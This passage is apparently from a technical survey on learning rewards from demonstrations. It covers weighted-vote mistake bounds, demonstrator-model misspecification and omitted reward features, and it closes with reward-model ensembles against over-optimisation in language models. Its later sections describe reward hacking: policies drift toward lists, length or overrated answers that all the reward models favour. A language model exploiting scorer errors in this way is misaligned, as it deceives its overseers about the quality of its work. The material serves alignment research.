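The true reward accepts every demonstration, so the learner never removes it. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward rejects the learner's answer and its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of candidates |R|. Hence

M ≤ log₂ |R|.

The learner makes at most 10 mistakes with 1,024 candidates and at most 2 with four, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many possible answers each question has.

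No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 10 mistakes. Suppose there are ten questions with two possible answers each, and the 1,024 candidates are all the possible answer sheets. Whichever answer the learner gives, the other could be right, so it can be wrong on all ten questions.

Joshi and colleagues show that removing candidates without doubling any weights can lead to far more mistakes. In their example, every question has the answers 0 and 1, and the true reward accepts only 1. The other 1,023 candidates all accept 0. On each question, a different pair of them rejects 1 and the rest accept it. On the first question, 0 gets 1,023 votes and 1 gets 1,022, so the learner answers 0, and the demonstration removes only the pair that rejected 1. This repeats, and the learner gets the first 511 questions wrong. With doubling, the true reward's weight is 2 by the second question, where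 the answers tie, and the learner makes at most two mistakes.

The bound applies to the true reward and to every other candidate that accepts all the demonstrations, so the learner can hedge across these candidates without knowing which one is right.

The vote also handles two kinds of candidate that cause problems for other rules. A zero reward accepts every answer, so it adds the same weight to each and never affects the choice. A reversed copy of the true reward rejects the first demonstration for which the answers differ in value, so the learner removes that candidate. Scaling down the reversed copy could get it past PAGAR's threshold, but it doesn't prevent the removal here because acceptance doesn't depend on scale.

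### New questions and imperfect demonstrators

To get a fixed policy from the vote, Joshi and colleagues go through the demonstrations once and save the voting rule used at each step. For each new question, the policy picks one saved rule at random. If all the questions are independent draws from the same source, 1,024 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations give an expected error of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Guaranteeing the same 1% with 95% confidence would take about 22,000 demonstrations, because that bound has larger constants. The vote's guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. By their reckoning, the guaranteed error for a one-step version of Syed and Schapire's game would still fall more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

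The assumption about the source of the questions matters when a learner moves to a new environment. The cleaning robot's rewards for charging and for red tiles would stay tied until it saw a demonstration in a building where the two rewards lead to different places. Until then, it could go to the wrong place on every run in that building.

Sometimes a learner can give several answers, and only one has to be right. If it can give three, it multiplies weights by 4 instead of 2, and with 1,024 candidates it fails at most five times.

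A single wrong demonstration can remove the true reward, so Joshi and colleagues also give a softer update. Each candidate has rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner gives the answer with the highest weighted reward. If an answer's gap is the amount by which it falls short of the best available answer under a candidate, the update multiplies that candidate's weight by

(1 + γ)^(gap of the learner's answer) · (1 − γ)^(gap of the demonstrated answer),

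where γ is now a step size between 0 and 1, not a discount factor. Under every candidate, the learner's total gap is then at most (1 + 2γ) times the demonstrator's total gap, plus log₂|R|/γ. If answers are either right or wrong and the demonstrator is wrong 20 times, γ = 1/2 and 1,024 candidates give a limit of 2·20 + 20 = 60 mistakes. Choosing γ well requires a rough idea of how often the demonstrator is wrong.

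Scale matters in this version too, because the bound is in each candidate's own units. With a perfect demonstrator and γ = 1/2, the bound is 20 points. If a complete failure loses only 0.01 points under the true reward, that allows 2,000 complete failures.

### Extending the vote to continuous rewards

Joshi and colleagues' peer-reviewed ICLR 2026 paper left continuous reward classes as an open problem. A reward with adjustable weights has infinitely many versions, so log₂|R| is infinite. Dewasurendra proposes a solution in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, a single-author preprint from August 2026 that seems to have no published review or reply yet. Its central proof is short and closely follows the proof for finite classes, so it is fairly easy to check.

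One approach is to replace the infinite class with a finite list of representatives. Rescale the rewards so that every gap lies between 0 and 1, and choose the list so that each reward in the class has a representative whose gaps are within ε of its own for every question and answer. Let N(ε) be the length of the shortest such list. A representative accepts an answer if the answer's gap under it is at most ε.

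The representative closest to the true reward then accepts every optimal demonstration. It accepts the learner's answer only if that answer's true gap is at most 2ε. Whenever the learner loses more than 2ε, this representative rejects the answer and its weight doubles, which can happen at most log₂N(ε) times. The learner could still lose up to 2ε in each remaining round, so the bound over T rounds is log₂N(ε) + 2εT. A smaller ε requires a longer list of representatives, and even with the best choice of ε, the bound grows with the logarithm of T.

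Dewasurendra's method uses lists at every accuracy, ε = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, in a single vote. The lists start with total weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, shared equally within each list, so all the weights sum to 1. In the list with ε = 2^(−j−1), the representative closest to the true reward starts with weight 2^(−j)/N(2^(−j−1)). It doubles whenever the learner loses more than 2^(−j), and it can't grow beyond 1, so

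number of rounds with a loss above 2^(−j) ≤ log₂N(2^(−j−1)) + j.

This tail bound holds for every j at once. Separate votes at each accuracy would not give this result, because they could produce different answers.

For many classes with d adjustable numbers, N(ε) is at most (A/ε)^d for some constant A. With d = 2 and A = 3, the learner loses more than 1/2 in at most 8 rounds, more than 1/4 in at most 11, and more than 1/8 in at most 14. Each halving of the loss adds only 3 rounds to the limit. Adding up the layers of loss, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2 and so on, gives

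total loss ≤ d(log₂A + 3) + 2,

or about 11.2 in this example, no matter how long the learner continues.

The tail bound also makes the scale of the true reward much less important. Shrinking the reward by a factor of 64 turns a loss of 1/2 into a loss of 1/128, but raises the limit on such failures only from 8 to 26, rather than 64-fold. A tiny reversed reward also does little harm. At coarse accuracies its representatives may accept every answer, which doesn't affect the vote, and at fine accuracies they reject the demonstrations.

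In linear recommendation, the learner picks an item from a menu, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of the item's d features. Dewasurendra proves that the total loss is of order d for any bounded menus. For example, suppose there are ten features, the weight vector has length at most 1, and the menus are finite, with items at most 2 apart in feature space. Then one choice can lose at most 2 points, and all choices together can lose at most about 96. Earlier general bounds grew either with the logarithm of the number of rounds or exponentially in d.

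A bound of order d is the best possible for continuous classes in general. Suppose there are d situations with two actions each, and a separate coin toss determines the right action in each situation. A learner that sees each situation once will choose wrongly in half of them on average, so if each wrong action loses 1 point, the expected loss is d/2. The length of the weight vector in this example grows with d. If the length is at most 1, the same construction gives a loss of order √d, so it doesn't by itself show that the result for linear recommendation is the best possible.

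For imperfect demonstrators, Dewasurendra uses a soft update like that of Joshi and colleagues. With γ = 1/4, the learner's total loss is at most about 7.7 times the demonstrator's, plus a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Other settings bring this factor as close to 1 as desired but increase the added term.

### Tests of the multiscale vote

Dewasurendra first tested the method on a simulated task with two features and two actions. In each of 512 rounds, an adversary chose from a fixed set of situations near the true decision boundary, picking the one in which the learner's current choice would lose the most. If no situation in the set would cause a loss, the adversary gave the learner only one option. The results are averages over 12 true rewards.

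| Method | Representatives | Mean total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy, ε = 1/4 | 13 | 88.92 |
| One accuracy, ε = 1/32 | 101 | 21.32 |
| Best single accuracy, chosen afterwards | 1,609 or 3,217 | 2.00 |
| All accuracies in one vote | 6,427 | 2.07 |

The vote over all accuracies did almost as well as the best single accuracy, so its practical advantage here is that nobody has to choose the accuracy in advance. Each method faced its own adversary, so the situations differed between methods.

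The second test used MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. Dewasurendra fitted a model that describes each film by two numbers and a general popularity score, then selected the ten users with the most ratings. For each user, the learner had every part of the model except the direction of the user's two-number taste vector. In each of 256 rounds, it chose from ten films that the user had rated, then received the user's highest-rated film among the ten as feedback.

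The average total loss was 3.53 for the multiscale vote, 7.74 for a learner that always chose the best film under a single estimate of the user's taste, and 14.82 for always choosing the film with the highest actual rating. The vote had a lower loss than the single-estimate learner for seven of the ten users, and a lower loss than choosing by actual rating for all ten.

But the fitted model defined the true reward in this test. If a user gave a film five stars and the model scored another higher, the user's choice counted as a mistake. So beating the user's ratings means matching the model more closely, not recommending films the user would enjoy more. The test does show that the vote can recover a hidden direction from noisy choices when the rest of the reward is right. Dewasurendra calls the test deliberately modest and notes that it doesn't cover predictions on unseen ratings.

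### Limits of the vote

The guarantees hold only if the true reward is in or close to the candidate class, and they can be too weak to use when the class is large. If a reward network has N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂|R| can be as high as 32N. With a million parameters, the bound for finite classes could therefore allow up to 32 million mistakes. Dewasurendra's bound for neural networks also grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

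Computation is a bigger obstacle. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and a single 32-bit parameter already gives about 4.3 billion candidates. For linear recommendation with ten features and 512 rounds, the standard construction would need around 10^35 representatives at the finest accuracy. The MovieLens test took only 1.62 seconds of processor time for all ten users because only one number was unknown for each user. Dewasurendra proves that the exact method takes polynomial time in such one-dimensional cases, but finding an efficient method for the general case remains an open problem. Joshi and colleagues suggest that simplified versions might work for fine-tuning language models, but have not tested any.

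The learner's policy may not be optimal for any one candidate. Suppose three candidates have equal weight, and r1 and r2 support the winning answer to the first question, r2 and r3 the winning answer to the second, and r1 and r3 the winning answer to the third. Each candidate then supports only two of the three winning answers. This is fine if only the answers matter, but the designer has no single candidate that explains the learner's choices. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a policy that is optimal for one candidate could achieve the same logarithmic bound.

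The theory also covers only single choices, although it extends to sequences of actions whose effects are certain. A learner can treat a whole sequence as one answer, as Joshi and colleagues do with the text a language model writes. The number of possible sequences doesn't affect the bound, but finding the one with the most votes may be hard. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, a fixed sequence of actions doesn't determine where it ends up, and the robot needs a policy that responds to each new state.

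## When all candidate rewards share the same error

A weighted vote, like the other hedges, protects the learner only if the true reward is in or near the candidate class. If every candidate has the same error, a policy can have low regret under all of them and still fail at the task.

### How close the true reward has to be

As noted earlier, a policy's regret under an average of the candidates is at most the average of its regrets under them. The reason is that no policy can earn more under the averaged reward than the average of the candidates' best returns. If r̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i and a policy π has a regret of at most m under every candidate, then

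Regret(π, r̄) = max_π′ Σ_i w_i U_i(π′) − Σ_i w_i U_i(π) ≤ Σ_i w_i [U_i* − U_i(π)] ≤ m.

Regret is convex in the reward, so a regret bound that holds for every candidate reward also holds for every weighted average of them. In the earlier example, policy B had a regret of 2 under both rewards. Under the equal average of those rewards, policies A, B and C return 5, 5 and 3.5, so B's regret is zero. Potential shaping leaves the bound unchanged, and multiplying r̄ by a positive number multiplies the bound by the same number.

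The true reward, t, can also lie a little outside this region. Suppose some candidate or average r gives every policy a return within ε of its return under t. The policy that is best under t earns at most ε more under t than under r, and the learned policy earns at most ε less. Hence

Regret(π, t) ≤ m + 2ε.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If two policies both have a return of 5 under r, a learner may pick either. If their returns under t are 4 and 6, then ε is 1 and the learner can lose 2, or 2ε.

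Here ε measures an error in returns, which can be far larger than the error in the reward for one state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate state, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn reward again. If it could reach the goal only once every 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal would earn an average of 1/1,000 of the goal's reward per step, while staying at the intermediate state would earn 1/20 per step under the proxy. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the intermediate state and never reaches the goal.

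No guarantee holds if the candidates form a finite list and t is not a combination of them with non-negative weights, even after shaping. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, there are two policies such that switching from one to the other never lowers the return under any candidate but lowers it under t. A learner that uses only the candidates' returns may make that switch, and the loss is limited only by the size of the part of t that the candidates miss.

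### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Learners usually infer all their candidate rewards using one model of how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions, so an error in that model can affect every candidate in the same way. Suppose the shortcut over red floor was closed during the demonstrations, but the learner assumes it was open. The learner then treats every detour as evidence that the demonstrator wants to avoid red floor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, credits Freedman, Shah and Dragan with studying this kind of error, in which the learner is wrong about the options the demonstrator had.

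In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the demonstrator model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Rescaling or shaping a reward does not change the distance.

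Provably, no continuous model of the demonstrator guarantees a distance below 1 if the observed policy can be even slightly off. For example, if a person follows the exponential choice rule with β = 1, a preference of only 0.01 points for turning left produces a left turn 50.25% of the time, and the opposite preference produces one 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This is a worst case, and a person with strong preferences would be much harder to misread.

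A wrong discount factor is more worrying because it can matter even when the preferences are clear. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance between the rewards can be at least 0.5 however small the error in the discount factor. They call such rewards nearly orthogonal, though by their definition a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner can add a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 for the storeroom without changing how well the reward fits. When the robot plans with the correct factor of 0.9, it gains 910 points by entering the storeroom and loses 900 by leaving a step later. The detour therefore gains 10 points, while turning right toward the customer is worth only 1. Limiting the size of rewards would prevent this particular failure, but it would not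 help if the true preference was small compared with the limit. The same theorem holds for small errors in the transition probabilities. A wrong β is harmless by this measure because the measure ignores scale.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, a model of the demonstrator can be almost right in every state and still lead to a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the largest possible. But the proof uses a model that is wrong at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

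They then assume that the action probabilities respond smoothly to the reward's parameters, in the sense that their logarithms are strongly concave with some constant c. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the true demonstrator and the model).

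With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.02. This bound can be much looser when the error comes from wrong beliefs about the environment. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 8 on the divergence and 16 on the squared error.

The experiments support the optimistic view. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the players became more accurate.

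But each of these tests had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the data identify a single best reward. Skalse and Abate also object that rewards whose parameters are close together can favour opposite behaviour, as 0.001r and −0.001r do. The two papers are compatible, because improving the demonstrator model probably helps in many ordinary tasks even though a small modelling error doesn't guarantee a small reward error.

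### A feature that every candidate omits

A designer can understand the demonstrator perfectly and still leave something out of the reward family. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The user's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

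Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. At first, improving revenue and quality also raises the total, which peaks at 20 when every attribute is 5. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and quality are both about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, below the initial 16.

Hedging over every weighting of revenue and quality doesn't change the outcome, because an average of rewards that all omit well-being also omits it. The minimax-regret choice is still 7.07 for each, and its largest regret across those weightings is about 2.9. Its regret under the true utility is about 5.9, and would be about 87 if well-being counted ten times as much as each other attribute.

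Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally. If resources are limited and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, optimisation that settles on one state pushes every missing attribute to its minimum. They also give conditions under which the loss grows without limit, mainly that a missing attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. The theorem assumes complete optimisation, so a cleaning robot that stops after tidying one room may do little damage to whatever its reward leaves out.

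### Preferences and irrationality

Adding every reward that could explain the behaviour to the candidate set does not solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R together with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy p(R), so any reward fits the observations if the planner ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. For example, someone who bumps into a table may be clumsily trying to avoid it or skilfully trying to hit it.

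Observing the person in more environments need not settle this, because a suitable planner can explain the behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. But three poor explanations are about as short as any:

- the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always produces the observed policy;
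- the reward gives a point for each observed action and the planner maximises immediate reward;
- the reward takes away a point for each observed action and the planner minimises immediate reward.

Reversing both a sensible reward and its planner also gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. The further claim that a sensible account of human preferences is longer than these three is a conjecture, supported by evidence about how complicated human biases are.

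If the candidate set contains both r and −r, a policy's regrets under the two add up to

[max U_r − U_r(π)] + [U_r(π) − min U_r] = max U_r − min U_r,

so at least one of them is half the full range of returns or more. If returns run from 0 to 10, every policy has a regret of at least 5 under r or −r. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues for this. Applied to all rewards between −1 and 1, it means that even the most cautious policy can suffer half the largest possible regret. A useful hedge therefore needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify.

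### Modest assumptions, other evidence and human review

The assumption may be quite weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational would be enough to learn the rest from data. They point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. In a narrow task such as delivering a parcel, it is hardly controversial to assume that the person is trying to deliver it and does better than they would by acting at random.

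That assumption excludes the zero reward and the reversed reward, but not the reward for copying each observed action, under which every mistake by the demonstrator is correct. The designer might exclude that one by requiring the reward to depend on outcomes, such as where the parcel ends up, but this brings back the risk of omitting an outcome that matters.

Some evidence suggests that an approximate model of human error is enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming the exponential choice rule greatly harmed inference in random environments and in simulated driving. But in many cases, a learner with the right type of irrationality and the wrong parameter did much better than one that assumed the exponential rule. In the driving test, allowing for short-sightedness helped even when the learner modeled the wrong form of it. A designer could therefore build candidate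 rewards from several models of the demonstrator, such as one who is careless, one who is short-sighted and one who misjudges the controls, and hedge across them.

Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. This works best when the sources have different weaknesses. The Lunar Lander players flew badly because they misjudged gravity, but they could probably have said which of two landings was better. For the cleaning robot, one question comparing a charger on grey floor with a bare red tile would separate the two rewards. But if neither the demonstrations nor the questions involve wet floor, its value remains unknown.

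Asking a person whenever the candidates disagree does not protect against an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for a group of judges that score the same answers. If each score equals the true quality plus an error, adding any amount h to an answer's quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves the scores and the disagreement unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

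Reviews at fixed intervals avoid this problem because they happen whether or not the candidates disagree. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a person regularly inspects the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. If the robot may waste resources, the maximin choice is to switch it off immediately. If it lowers one attribute only when doing so improves another, frequent review can guarantee progress. The person rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources and updates the proxy as the situation changes. In the recommendation example, the person rewards revenue and quality until all four attributes are at 5.

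A robot that could hold fixed every attribute missing from the proxy would also be safe, since any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. Combining this with regular review leads to the best attainable state in the paper's model. Both remedies are hard to carry out, because the person has to notice what matters before much damage is done and the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

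### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models run into shared errors on a large scale. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to agree with those choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). If they optimise too far against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

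A reward model with a small average error can still steer a policy towards overrated answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how optimisation concentrates on answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of answers by 5 points and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is only 0.05, but a batch of 500 independent answers has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one overrated answer.

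An ensemble uses several reward models, R_1 to R_k, to score each answer. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ_i R_i;
- the worst case, min_i R_i;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
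| Y | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Between X and Y, the mean picks X because one model rates it very highly, but the other two rules pick Y. If Z is a bad answer that all three models overrate, every rule picks Z. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score separately for each answer, as the lava planner did for each step.

Recent work makes it possible to calculate how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If k models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, Afrin and Shihab show that averaging them is as good as averaging

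k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for accuracy. In its formula, if one model is right 84% of the time, five independent models are right 98.7% of the time together, but with a correlation of 0.5 no number of models gets past 92.1%.

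Searching over more answers makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound of 2√(2v ln K) on the expected loss of quality from picking the highest-scoring of K answers, where v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. If each model's error is normally distributed with variance 1, the bound for K = 1,000 is about 5.8 with five models at ρ = 0.5 and 5.3 with infinitely many. Five uncorrelated models would lower it to 3.3. The bound assumes that the error distribution stays the same during the search, which may not hold for a language model in training because it keeps changing its answers in response to the scores.

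Making the models in an ensemble differ costs money. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, in which the models share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added components called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the adapters gave better protection. Models that share a network may also share its errors, so the cheapest ensemble may protect little better than a single model.

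Another approach is to search for a reward model's mistakes and train it on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for answers that one model scores above an ordinary answer and on which two models strongly disagree. It adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data, with the answer it found marked as worse, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds. This is evidence that the retrained model lacks the errors the search can find, but because the search relies on disagreement, it will tend to miss answers that both models overrate.

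*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used reward models to train Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models tended to drift less from their original behaviour when the reward models had been adversarially trained. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model in 57.7% of cases and the original in 37.3%. Stronger adversarial training was not significantly better than a medium amount. The judge may have shared errors with the reward models, and drifting less is an improvement only if the drift avoided was harmful.

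The recent work closest to the imitation methods is *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It trains a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, instead of a short list of trained reward models, and shows that this is equivalent to optimising one objective with an added penalty. The set can therefore include errors that no trained model reveals. But the designer still has to choose how much correlation to require, and two rewards can agree closely on typical behaviour while differing sharply on the rare behaviour that optimisation finds.

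### The ensemble experiments of 2023

Most of what researchers know about ordinary ensembles comes from two 2023 studies that used models that are very small by current standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five small models on the choices of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they used in place of human judgement. In some tests, they reversed 25% of those choices to imitate human disagreement.

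In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean data and about 75% with noisy data. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the data were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalised scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

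Ensembles probably help less than these results suggest. The wrong labels were random, so different models had some chance of making different mistakes. If the human judges had all preferred confident-sounding answers, every model would have learned the same preference.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models built from different language models picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

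The table gives results for the largest ensembles on a summarisation task, using the mean score and best-of-n sampling. A win means a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same starting network | 87.3% |
| Five models from different starting networks | 90% |

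The cautious ways of combining scores made little difference here, and taking the mean usually performed best or close to it. Preference data determine each model's scores for a given question only up to an added constant, which would make the minimum across models meaningless. To set this constant, Eisenstein and colleagues pushed the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. About 8% of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, with no clear difference in frequency between preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, while on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured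 these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers are far from the training data.

They also detected more reward hacking with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with the larger reward model trained on it. However, Afrin and Shihab show that if a researcher treats one judge as the truth, independent noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the researcher may see a shared error where there is none. They propose using two outside judges with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks the answer and a separate reward model.

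### Which findings apply to imitation

The argument about shared errors applies directly to imitation because its algebra holds wherever the scores come from. Candidates inferred from the same demonstrations, with the same features and the same model of the expert, can share errors just as reward models built from one starting network can. A thousand posterior samples can all be based on the same false assumption, such as that the expert could have taken a shortcut that was actually closed.

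The gains measured with ensembles don't transfer so easily to a set such as PAGAR's. Ensemble members usually differ because of random seeds, so their disagreement reflects chance in training. PAGAR's set can include rewards that an ordinary training run would never produce. It could therefore cover more of the ambiguity than an ensemble of five, but it also introduces conflicts and differences of scale that models trained on the same preferences may largely avoid.

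Adversarial training is harder to apply to imitation. People can compare a suspicious answer with a good one and say which is worse, but the 2025 method simply assumes that its unusual answers are worse, much as GAIL treats any behaviour that differs from the expert's as a mistake. In imitation, a new environment may require unusual behaviour. Judging a robot's new route around a wall therefore requires some evidence about the route itself, such as a person's judgement or a test of whether the parcel arrived.

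Penalising drift from the original policy has a similar weakness. For a language model, the penalty keeps answers close to those that the reward models can score reliably. Penalising an imitation learner for drifting from a copy of the expert would likewise limit the damage in the training building from a missing feature. But in a building where the expert's route is blocked or dangerous, it would favour the wrong behaviour.
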